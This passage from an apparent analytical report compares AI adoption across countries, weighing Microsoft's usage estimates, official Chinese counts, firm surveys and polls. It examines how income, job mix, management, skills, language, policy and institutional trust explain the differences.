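The last step is the least reliable. The researchers assume that people who use AI on a computer are no more or less likely than others to use it on a phone, which gives an overlap of 16.5 percent of 16.5 percent. But the same people probably do both. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to cause a slight overestimate, but in the example the overestimate could be large. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true rate would be 16.5 percent, not 30.3.

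Mixing in the world average pulls unusual countries towards the middle, so a European country with heavy use and strict privacy habits would look more ordinary than it is. The computer score is also relative, because it treats the countries with the most computers as though everyone there had one.

Some small or poor countries have too little data for their own estimate, so the researchers give them a regional average. Burundi gets the East African rate of 6.4 percent. Because few people there are online, this implies that 55 percent of its internet users use AI, which is close to Singapore's rate and hard to believe. Small differences in rank mean little, and the method is probably best at showing changes over time in rich countries with many Windows computers.

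### How many people in China use AI?

In Microsoft's 2025 figures, the AI adoption rate was 26.3 percent in the United States and 15.4 percent in China, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), citing the official internet centre, reported that China had more than 700 million generative AI users and an adoption rate above 50 percent by the end of June 2026.

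Part of this gap comes from the dates. Microsoft's 15.4 percent averages data going back to late 2024, before DeepSeek's release in January 2025 brought a rush of new users. The most recent rate in Misra and colleagues' data is 20 percent, or 195 million people. But the internet centre had already counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than two and a half times as many.

The two sources also divide by different populations, so they disagree by more than their percentages suggest. Microsoft counts users aged 15 to 64 as a share of people that age, about 975 million in China. The internet centre divides all its users by the whole population of 1.4 billion. If 85 percent of its 700 million users were of working age, China's working-age rate would be about 61 percent, third on Microsoft's list, behind Singapore.

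Microsoft probably undercounts Chinese AI users. Misra and colleagues' list of AI services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Many Chinese people also go online mainly by phone. The method infers phone use from general web traffic, but much of what people do on Chinese phones happens in apps that web-traffic counters do not record.

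The official figure of 700 million, by contrast, is probably too high. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, describes it as a calculated estimate. The centre ordinarily counts anyone aged six or over who has been online in the past six months as an internet user, and an equally loose definition of an AI user would include people who tried a chatbot once. People who read the AI answer at the top of a search page might also tell a surveyor that they use AI. An official body in a country that is promoting AI has little reason to choose a strict definition.

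Surveys give higher rates than Microsoft in other countries too. The Bank of Korea's figure for AI use at work is 1.6 times Microsoft's latest rate in South Korea and 1.3 times in the United States. Dividing China's 61 percent by these ratios gives between 37 and 47 percent. This estimate is crude, because the Bank of Korea asked only people with jobs and its American figure may be older than Microsoft's. But it suggests that the share of people using AI in China is at least close to the American share and quite possibly higher.

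### How much people and firms use it

Microsoft's rate measures the share of people who use AI, not how much each of them uses it. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts as much as a programmer who runs coding agents all day.

Anthropic publishes an index that comes closer to measuring the amount of use. It divides a country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. In the September 2025 edition, the United States had 21.6 percent of the conversations and about 6 percent of the working-age population, which gives an index of 3.6. Israel led with 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6, then Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. India's index was 0.27.

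The United States ranks much higher in this index than in Microsoft's. This could mean that Americans who use AI use it heavily, but it could also reflect who chooses Claude. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so countries with many software companies, such as Israel, will score well. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the index does not count use of other companies' chatbots.

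Official surveys of firms rank countries differently again. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. Denmark led with 42 percent, followed by Finland and Sweden, while Romania had about 5 percent. Denmark was only 22nd in Microsoft's table for the first quarter of 2026, behind Spain and Hungary. One reason may be that many Danish firms use AI in production or administration even though most Danes don't use a chatbot themselves. Microsoft's figure would also be too low if few Danes share their diagnostic data.

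The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then changed the question to include any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the rate rose to about 18 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from the new wording. The firms that said yes employed about 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The American survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees and Eurostat's does not, so the United States could easily be ahead among firms of similar size, even though its overall rate is 18 percent and the EU's is 20 percent.

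In China, more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers, which Chinese statistics define as those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (a little under $3 million), were using AI by June 2026, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The figure is not comparable with either Western survey because it covers only manufacturing, where a camera that spots faulty parts on an assembly line may count as AI. It fits other signs that China is strong in industrial uses. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that the think tank was impressed by Chinese firms' use of AI in the physical world.

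### Share of people or number of people

The largest countries lead when ranked by number of AI users instead of the percentage of people who use AI. China was first with 195 million users, even on Microsoft's low estimate. Microsoft's 2025 rate for India was only 14.2 percent, but India has nearly a billion people of working age, so it had about 140 million users. The United States had about 57 million, and Singapore had fewer than 3 million.

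| Measure | Leading country | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people using generative AI, mid-2026 | UAE, 73.3% | 33.0% (21st) |
| Number of users, mid-2025 | China, 195 million | about 57 million (3rd) |
| Use of Claude relative to population, 2025 | Israel, 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Workers using generative AI for work, major countries, 2026 | South Korea, 66.5% | 43% |
| Firms using AI, EU and United States, 2025 | Denmark, 42% | about 18%, including very small firms |

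Researchers can also measure AI use only among people with an internet connection. In Misra and colleagues' data, 9.7 percent of working-age people in Pakistan use AI, compared with 26.5 percent in Germany. Among those who are online, the figures are 33.5 percent in Pakistan and 28.2 percent in Germany.

### Do the countries that make AI use it more?

Worldwide, making AI and using it tend to go together, largely because wealth helps with both. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per head and the share of people using AI. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are in opposite orders. The United States, like Denmark, had a lower rate of use than its income would predict, but it was still within the range of 25 to 45 percent where most rich countries fell.

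Among rich countries, the connection between making AI and using it almost disappears. Five of the 25 countries with the highest rates of use in the first quarter of 2026 had produced a notable model in 2025: France, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and the United States. Those five averaged 39 percent, and the other twenty averaged 41 percent, or 38 without the UAE and Singapore. Selecting countries for high use makes a connection harder to find, but use is also nearly unrelated to researchers per head, with a rank correlation of about −0.1 across the fifteen countries the Stanford survey charts. Singapore is near the top on both measures, but Finland has many researchers per head and modest use, while the UAE and France have fewer researchers per head and higher use.

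The United States and China lead in making AI because of their size. Training a frontier model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one, so the ability to do it depends on total resources, and these two countries have far more capital, engineers and customers than any other. Size doesn't give a country the same advantage in the share of its people who use AI. The United States therefore leads in models, but a smaller share of its people use AI than in Ireland or Norway. China could be ahead of both in use if the official count is more accurate than Microsoft's.

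## Why do some countries adopt AI faster than others?

Rich countries adopt AI faster than poor ones mainly because of differences in electricity, internet access and the kind of work people do. These factors explain much less of the differences among rich countries, where employers and skills seem to matter more.

### Income, electricity and internet access

Richer countries use more AI on every measure that covers the whole world. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head used Claude about 0.7 percent more per head. At that rate, a country with twice the GDP per head of another would use Claude about 60 percent more per head.

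Income affects AI adoption partly through things people need before they can use a chatbot. Microsoft reports these for its two groups of countries, the Global North and the Global South, in the first quarter of 2026.

| Share of people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Using the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
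| Using generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

For every 100 people with basic digital skills, about 39 people in the North use AI, compared with about 32 in the South. If the South had the North's electricity, internet and skills, and people with those skills used AI at the same rate as now, its AI usage would rise from 15.4 to about 22 percent, closing more than half of the gap. The largest loss in the South is of people who have electricity but do not use the internet.

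The calculation is rough because the AI figures cover people of working age, the other figures cover whole populations, and some of the data is from 2024. Microsoft also lowers its estimates where computers are scarce, so some link between equipment and AI use is built into the numbers.

Within a rich country, where nearly everyone has internet access, income predicts AI use less well than it does across countries. Appel and colleagues found that income explained less than half of the variation in Claude use between American states. Utah used Claude far more per person than California, although California is richer and has Silicon Valley.

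### The kind of work people do

Because AI suits office work better than farming, a country's mix of jobs affects how much it uses AI as well as how much it could gain. Office and professional jobs make up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique, according to Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*. They used such figures to estimate the exposure of 141 countries:

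national exposure = the sum, over all occupations, of (share of workers in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)

Suppose office jobs have an AI exposure score of 0.4 and all other jobs 0.2. A country with 60 percent of its workers in offices would average 0.32, and one with 10 percent would average 0.22. Murugan and colleagues found that a difference of 0.10 was associated with an AI usage rate about 20 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure. Actual scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial industry.

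They then tested how much of the variation between countries they could explain with income per head and the share of white-collar jobs. On this scale, 100 percent means the formula predicts every country exactly, and zero means it does no better than guessing the average every time.

| Measure of AI use | Countries | Income alone | White-collar share alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
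| Rank in ChatGPT messages per head, 2025 | 88 | 87% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude use per working-age person, February 2026 | 114 | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Microsoft's usage rate, first quarter of 2026 | 106 | 60% | 65% | 67% |

A country's wealth and its share of white-collar jobs together explain AI adoption barely better than either does alone, because rich countries are mostly the ones with many office workers. Adding a country's exposure to AI explains almost nothing more, since the share of white-collar jobs already determines most of that exposure. The data cannot separate the effect of being rich from the effect of having office jobs, and they leave out China, for which Murugan and colleagues had no suitable employment figures.

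The unexplained third of the variation in Microsoft's figures includes the countries whose adoption people most want to explain. Based on exposure alone, adoption in the UAE should be about 9 percentage points below that in the United States, but it was 39 points above. Singapore should be about 9 points ahead of the United States and was 32 ahead, while France should be level and was more than 16 ahead. Something other than exposure raised adoption in these countries, unless Microsoft's method overstates it.

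The mix of jobs also helps explain the gap in adoption between the United States and Europe. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in seven countries early in 2026 and found that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent in the six European countries. To see how much of this gap came from workforce differences, they estimated what European use would be if Europeans had the same ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes as Americans.

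Suppose half of one country's workers have office jobs. If 60 percent of office workers and 20 percent of other workers use AI, the overall rate is 40 percent. In a second country, only 30 percent of workers have office jobs, and 50 percent of office workers and 20 percent of other workers use AI, so the overall rate is 29 percent. If the second country had the first one's mix of jobs, its rate would be 35 percent. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for 6 of the 11 percentage points between them, and something else accounts for the other 5.

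In the real data, the make-up of the workforce also accounted for about 55 percent of the gap, and occupation, industry and firm size explained more of it than age and education did. Workforce make-up accounted for all of Sweden's gap but left much of the gap in Germany, France and Italy unexplained.

Firm size matters because much of the cost of starting to use AI is fixed. If it costs $50,000 to connect an AI system to a company's records, and the system saves $500 a year for each employee, a firm with 1,000 employees recovers the money in about five weeks, while a firm with 20 employees takes five years. In the European Central Bank's survey of late 2025, 87 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 60 percent of those with fewer than ten. But in every size class, between 7 and 8 percent of firms made significant use of it. Size seems to affect whether a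 firm uses AI much more than how heavily it uses it.

### Management and the cloud

The make-up of the workforce accounts for part of the gap in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and employers who tell their staff to use AI and give them the tools account for most of the rest. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) reports that, in Bick and colleagues' comparison, workforce make-up and employers' encouragement together accounted for more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six European countries.

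Well-managed firms are more likely to encourage workers to use AI. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employers rewarded good performance, promoted people on merit and dealt with poor performance. AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher in firms that scored one standard deviation higher on these questions, roughly the step from an average firm to one better than five in six. Across countries, the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services had a correlation of 0.83 with scores from the World Management Survey, in which researchers interview factory managers about how they run their plants. Economists had already linked American firms' heavier spending on computers in the 1990s to management.

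Employer encouragement is the best explanation so far for the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe, but the evidence does not prove that encouragement causes use. A manager may buy licences because half the office is already using a free chatbot. Bick and colleagues also asked the same workers about their own use and about their employers, and people who like AI may notice encouragement more. The result applies only to use at work, and Microsoft's figures, which include use at home, put France far ahead of the United States.

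The gap is large enough to affect productivity. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.3 percent of all working time in the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 percent in the European countries. Bick and colleagues estimate that this difference gives the United States a labour productivity advantage of 0.5 to 1.3 percent.

A firm also needs its records in a form that software can access. Most AI services run in the cloud, on rented computers that firms use over the internet, so a company whose customer files sit in old programs on its own machines has to move them first. Appel and colleagues suggest that this work may hold back businesses that want AI to do complicated tasks, because a model can only use the information it receives. According to Eurostat, 78 percent of Finnish firms, 72 percent of Swedish firms and 70 percent of Danish firms bought cloud services in 2023, compared with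 18 percent of Romanian firms. The same countries are at the top and bottom of the EU for firms' use of AI. But countries where more firms use the cloud also tend to have better management, larger firms and higher incomes, so we can't tell from these rankings how much cloud use itself contributes to AI adoption.

### Skills

Workers use AI more readily where computers are already part of the job. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most conducted in early 2024. It found that 12 percent of workers used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

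Henseke measured, country by country, how much more likely people in jobs exposed to AI were to use it than people in other jobs. This gap was large in high-adoption countries but close to zero in countries such as Romania and Portugal, where even workers whose tasks suited AI rarely used it. The gap had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of workers who used a computer almost all the time. Among countries with similar computer use, the gap was also larger where more workers received training of any kind (a correlation of 0.49), but not where more workers were graduates.

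Henseke's finding that broad workforce training mattered more than the number of people with degrees fits Ding's idea of skill infrastructure. But Bick and colleagues found that AI training did not predict use, whereas encouragement and access to tools did. General training may be a sign that employers invest in their staff, which a short course on writing prompts cannot reproduce. Henseke's interviews took place when AI tools were much weaker, and 35 countries is a small sample for separating the effect of training from the effects of other traits that well-run economies share.

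Firms themselves name skills as their main obstacle. The European Central Bank put its questions to 5,067 firms in 12 euro-area countries. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report that use ranged from 85 percent of firms in the Netherlands to 65 percent in Ireland and 52 percent in Italy. Significant use reached 23 percent of firms in the Netherlands and 28 percent in information technology and research, against 7 percent overall. Firms that did not use AI, or used it only a little or moderately, gave these reasons:

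| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 25% |
| Worries about data, privacy or ethics | 19% |
| Does not work with existing systems | 19% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 16% |
| Distrust of the results | 13% |
| Costs exceed the benefits | 9% |

The shares add up to about 100 even though each firm could name two reasons, so they are probably shares of all answers, and more than a quarter of firms may have named skills. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports a much higher Eurostat figure of 70.3 percent. Eurostat asks only firms that have considered AI but do not use it, which leaves out those that never saw a reason to try it.

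In *Adopting and investing in AI* (2026), Ferrando and colleagues looked only at firms that did not use AI. Of these, 30 percent said it was not useful to them, about 20 percent cited a lack of skills, and about 20 percent cited unsuitable systems. A plumbing company that sees no use for AI won't train its staff to use it. Skills shortages seem to limit how far firms go once they have started using AI, but many firms have not yet found a reason to start.

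The ECB reports that nearly half of the firms not using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026. But non-users expected to put only 4 percent of their investment into AI, compared with 20 percent among significant users, so the gap between them may widen. Ireland shows the opposite pattern to Denmark. Its firms came second to last in this survey, while its people came third in Microsoft's ranking.

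### Language

A chatbot that makes mistakes in Japanese is less useful in Japan, and early models made many. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model behind the first ChatGPT scored 70 percent in English and about 50 percent in Japanese. By 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o had cut the gap to 9 points, and Microsoft reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test.

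Use then rose quickly in Japan and South Korea. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the usage rate grew by 57 percent in South Korea and 48 percent in Japan, compared with 25 percent in the United States, 22 percent in Germany and 18 percent in Australia. Microsoft considers AI models' better language ability one of the main causes, and notes that South Korean use jumped after GPT-5 came out.

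The timing fits the idea that better language ability in AI models raised adoption, but nobody has run a controlled test. Another possible cause is the spring 2025 craze for turning photographs into Studio Ghibli-style pictures, which brought ChatGPT many new users in Asia and takes little language ability. GPT-4o had already closed more than half of the gap in Japanese by August 2024, yet Japanese use was still only 16.7 percent in early 2025. Even with the language gap gone, Japan remains well below Germany, so language was at most one of several things holding back adoption.

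The problem is more serious for languages with fewer resources. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The number of speakers explained only 30 percent of the variation in the number of models.

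These figures measure the supply of models, and people can use a large commercial model in a language that has few models of its own. Pakistan is a useful check, because Misra and colleagues found that its internet users were more likely than Germany's to use AI. But many educated Pakistanis read English, and Pakistanis who do not may still be offline.

### Price and regulation

Price cannot explain the gap between rich countries, because tools such as ChatGPT cost about the same in the United States and Europe. Few firms in the European survey complained about cost, and Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude were not very sensitive to price, though their data cover only businesses that already paid for it. Price matters much more for individuals in poorer countries. A $20 monthly subscription is less than 0.3 percent of average income in the United States but between 8 and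 9 percent in India. Free versions exist, and in 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month (under $5), but the strongest models and heavy use still cost money.

Regulation explains little of the difference in AI adoption within the EU. Firms in Denmark and Romania work under the same European data and AI laws, but Danish firms are about eight times as likely to use AI. Regulation is still a popular explanation for Europe's position, and Euronews (2026) reports that legal uncertainty and data privacy are among the main barriers to adoption in Eurostat's 2025 figures.

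Data protection law could still explain part of the difference in AI adoption between the EU and the United States, even though Bick and colleagues found that differences in the workforce and in employers' encouragement account for nearly all of it. A company worried about data protection may not encourage its staff to use AI, and the comparison would then count the effect of the law as an effect of management.

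### What governments have done

Governments have mostly launched or expanded their adoption programmes after use had begun to climb, which makes the programmes hard to credit.

The UAE and Singapore started earliest. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its public schools began teaching AI from kindergarten onwards in the 2025–26 school year. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has set aside 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) to put AI into all its government services by 2027. Singapore has given citizens aged 25 and over credits to spend on training since 2015, and in 2024 it added 4,000 Singapore dollars in credits for those over 40. Its civil servants have had a government chatbot since 2023.

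Both countries use far more AI than their mix of jobs would predict, as would be expected if their programmes had worked. But the UAE's rate of AI use was already 59.4 percent in early 2025, before the new school lessons began. About nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, many of them young adults who came to work, so its population is unlike any in Europe. Heavy investment in internet connections and digital training, which Patterson points to, is a more plausible explanation than any single recent scheme.

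South Korea's record is mixed. Its government introduced textbooks with built-in AI tutors in March 2025. Teachers and parents objected, and within five months parliament had stripped the books of their status as official textbooks. President Lee Jae-myung then proposed about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. AI use rose by nearly 5 percentage points in the second half of 2025, before any of that money was available.

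China has the most ambitious targets. Its AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025, calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Penetration could refer to people, firms or devices, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether the targets have been met. By the official count, generative AI users rose from 249 million to 515 million in the half-year to June 2025, before the detailed plan, and by about 185 million in the following year. DeepSeek's release explains the first increase better than policy does, although the government had been using the AI Plus slogan since March 2024. Growth would have slowed anyway as fewer people were left to join.

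The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, provides about €1 billion for AI adoption in public services and ten industries, including health care, energy and manufacturing. It also encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving a problem, and turns the EU's network of digital advice centres into places where small firms can try AI. Separately, the EU wants 75 percent of firms to use AI, cloud computing or large-scale data analysis by 2030. The survey that found firms' use of AI had risen to 20 percent closed before the strategy could have had any effect.

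The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about building AI, but it also calls for test sites where companies can try AI under a regulator's supervision, retraining for workers, and access to frontier models for federal employees whose work would benefit. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to supply their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. American AI use rose by 6.7 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 6.3 points in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland and Norway. The plan has therefore had no visible effect on national use. Its effect on government offices could still be large, but it would not show in the national figure because federal workers are too small a group.

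### Why production gets more money

Governments spend much more on policies for AI production than on policies for deployment. Production policies fund research, chips and data centres, while deployment policies train workers, help small firms and use government purchases to spread AI.

| | For production | For deployment |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion for up to five very large AI data centres | About €1 billion for the Apply AI strategy |
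| South Korea, 2026 proposal | 7.5 trillion won for infrastructure and talent | 2.6 trillion won for AI in industry, daily life and public services |
| United States | $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories | About $175 million a year for advising small manufacturers |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The European data centres would also use private money, South Korea's figure for talent includes training, and ordinary school budgets also build skills. The American advice programme, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, is a yearly expense, while the chip subsidies are a single sum. But even over ten years, the programme would cost less than a twentieth as much as the subsidies. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to stop funding it.

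These sums fit Ding's suggestion that few people lobby for widely shared benefits. Five data centres for €20 billion means €4 billion each, enough for a company or a region to fight hard for one. But €1 billion divided among the EU's roughly 26 million small and medium-sized firms is about €40 each, too little for a firm to lobby for. A politician can open a data centre before the next election, whereas better bookkeeping in thousands of firms offers no such public event. Governments can also defend production spending as national security. Deployment policy is split among the ministries of education, health, labour and industry, so often no single minister has much to gain from it.

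Some of the imbalance is defensible. A firm that gains from using AI has its own reason to pay for it, whereas few private investors would build a chip factory for national security. Public money is easiest to justify where firms invest too little on their own. Training is the usual example, because an employer who pays for it may lose the worker to a competitor.

Small firms may also need credit to adopt AI. Ferrando and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms with publicly subsidised loans were about 8 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms without them. However, firms already planning to modernise may be more likely to apply for such loans.

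Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same European survey. About 80 percent of firms underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. The researchers told a random half of the firms the true figure for businesses of their size, sector and country, a step that costs almost nothing. Those firms then planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their investment into AI than the others, compared with an average share of 9 percent. The experiment measured planned rather than actual spending, and some of the extra investment may come from fear of falling behind rather than a good use for AI.

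## Does trust in institutions speed up adoption?

People who trust AI are more likely to use it, but countries where people are more trusting do not reliably use it more. Thais are enthusiastic about AI but use little of it, while the French are among the most sceptical people in the world and use it a great deal. Trust probably matters most where someone else decides to use AI, as in a hospital or a benefits office, and least where people can try a chatbot themselves and stop using it at any time.

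### The system, the seller and the supervisor

*Institutional trust* is people's confidence in the governments, companies and professions that introduce and supervise a technology. It is separate from trust in the technology itself. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) define trust in an AI system as a willingness to be vulnerable to it, by relying on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. Their survey, funded by the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought AI systems were technically capable, but only 52 percent thought they were safe and ethical.

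A woman who asks a chatbot for a recipe needs almost no trust in it, because the worst result is a bad dinner. If she uses it to fill in her tax return, she has to trust its answers, and if she uploads her payslips, she also has to trust the company to keep them private. If her hospital starts using AI to help read mammograms, she has not chosen the software and cannot check its work, so her consent depends on what she thinks of the hospital and of the regulator that allowed it. Parents whose school brings in an AI tutor and office workers whose employer uses AI to assess them are in much the same position.

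People trust AI more in some settings than in others. Gillespie and colleagues found that 52 percent were willing to trust AI in health care but only 42 percent in human resources, and suggest that confidence in doctors explains part of the difference. Edelman, a public relations firm, polled about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that 46 percent of American employees were comfortable with their employer's use of AI, while fewer than one in five Americans were comfortable with the government's. Only 27 percent trusted chief executives in general to tell the truth about generative AI, while 71 percent trusted their friends and family.

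### What people told pollsters

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent trusted neither. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

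People in much of Asia view AI more favorably. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), based on the polling company Ipsos' annual survey of about 30 countries, reports that 52 percent of people were excited about products that use AI and 53 percent were nervous. Opinions differ widely between countries. In the 2024 survey, 77 percent of Thais said such products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans and 36 percent of the Dutch. In Edelman's poll, 87 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in the United Kingdom and 32 percent in the United States.

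Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In the Stanford HAI survey, an average of 54 percent of people across the countries covered trusted their own government to do so. The share was 81 percent in Singapore and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of any country covered.

### Comparing trust with use

If trust in institutions decided how fast countries adopt AI, the most trusting countries would use it most. Edelman's (2026) trust index averages the shares of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The table compares this index with Microsoft's estimates of AI use.

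| Country | Trust in institutions, 2026 | Working-age people using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 80 | 73.3% |
| Thailand | 65 | 13.4% |
| Singapore | 64 | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 47 | 49.9% |
| United States | 47 | 33.0% |
| France | 42 | 49.6% |
| Japan | 38 | 24.7% |

Singapore and Thailand have almost the same level of trust, but Singapore's rate of use is nearly five times as high. Ireland and the United States have the same level of trust, but their rates of use differ by 17 points.

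Fifteen rich countries appear both in Edelman's index and in Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026. The rank correlation between trust and AI use is about 0.4 across these countries, but only about 0.05 without the UAE and Singapore. Trust in AI itself, as measured by Gillespie and colleagues, has a correlation with use of about 0.3 across 21 rich countries, which could easily be chance with so few countries. Norway is high on both lists and Japan is low on both, but France had the fifth-lowest trust of all 47 countries and one of the highest rates of use. Microsoft lists mainly countries with high use, so the link might be somewhat stronger across the full range of countries.

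Enthusiasm may not reliably predict how fast use grows, either. Thailand's usage rate rose by 36 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, about twice the world's increase. But use grew almost as fast in Japan, where people were less willing to trust AI than in any other country in Gillespie and colleagues' survey except Finland.

### Why the comparison misleads

Income distorts the comparison because poorer countries tend to be more trusting and have fewer people who can use AI. In the emerging economies that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed, 57 percent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Ipsos found that excitement about AI followed people's economic outlook. Young Thais who expect to be better off in ten years may see AI as part of that improvement, but fewer Thais than French people have an office job in which to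 use it.

Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that people in rich countries are warier of AI partly because more of their jobs consist of tasks it could automate. AI is also useful for those tasks, so if she is right, exposure to automation would both raise use and lower enthusiasm, which would fit the pattern in France.

An example with invented numbers shows how trust can help in every country and still fail to predict which country uses AI more.

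| | Share who trust AI | Use among those who trust it | Use among the rest | National rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 70% | 20% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Richer country | 35% | 65% | 40% | 48.8% |

In both countries, people who trust AI use it more, yet the richer country uses it three times as much despite having less trust. If the richer country raised trust by 10 points, its usage rate would rise by 2.5 points. If the poorer country had the richer one's jobs, schools and internet connections, its usage rate would rise by 42 points with no change in trust.

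The surveys may also reach different kinds of people. Ipsos warns that its respondents in Thailand and several other emerging economies are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80 percent of people in emerging economies used AI at least every few months, with India among the highest, whereas Microsoft put India's rate at 14.2 percent in 2025. Much of the enthusiasm measured in poorer countries probably comes from people who are already online and using AI.

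### Does trust come before use?

Data on individuals avoid some of these problems, because people in the same country face roughly the same laws and buy the same products. NORC polled 1,090 American adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Among people who used AI every day in their personal lives, 80 percent had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 56 percent of occasional users and 20 percent of those who never used it. Combined with the size of each group, these figures imply that about 85 percent of Americans who trusted AI's information used it at least occasionally, compared with about 40 percent of the others.

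Even if trust caused the entire 45-point gap, a 10-point rise in the share of Americans who trust AI would raise use by 4.5 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because people with more education and income tend to both trust AI more and use it more. Only 35 percent of people with household incomes below $30,000 trusted AI's information, compared with 58 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more, and richer people are also more likely to have jobs that call for using AI.

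Using AI also seems to build trust in it. In the four countries where Edelman could make the comparison, trust in AI was at least 36 points higher among people who said it had helped them understand complex ideas than among people who said it had made no difference. Bad experiences seldom explain hostility to AI, since only 18 percent of the users who rejected its growing role reported a very bad one.

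Recent polls do not suggest that Americans had to view AI favorably before they would use it. Between April and November 2025, the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent in NORC's polls. Between August and November, the share who thought AI would make society worse rose slightly, from 51 to 54 percent. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, who use AI the most. People aged 30 to 44 were the least trusting age group in NORC's November poll, but 65 percent of them used AI, compared with 50 percent of the more trusting over-60s.

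Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use across all their respondents, so differences in trust are associated with about 23 percent of the variation in use. In their statistical model of what produces trust, confidence in institutions and existing safeguards was by far the strongest influence, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. This means that a person one standard deviation higher on the institutional measure would be 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, if the other influences stayed the same. But the 0.62 is partly a correlation of trust with itself, because one of the questions behind the institutional measure asked whether there were enough safeguards to make the person comfortable with AI, and someone who says yes has nearly said that they trust AI. The model also predicts whether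 people approve of AI rather than whether they use it, and many people use things they do not approve of.

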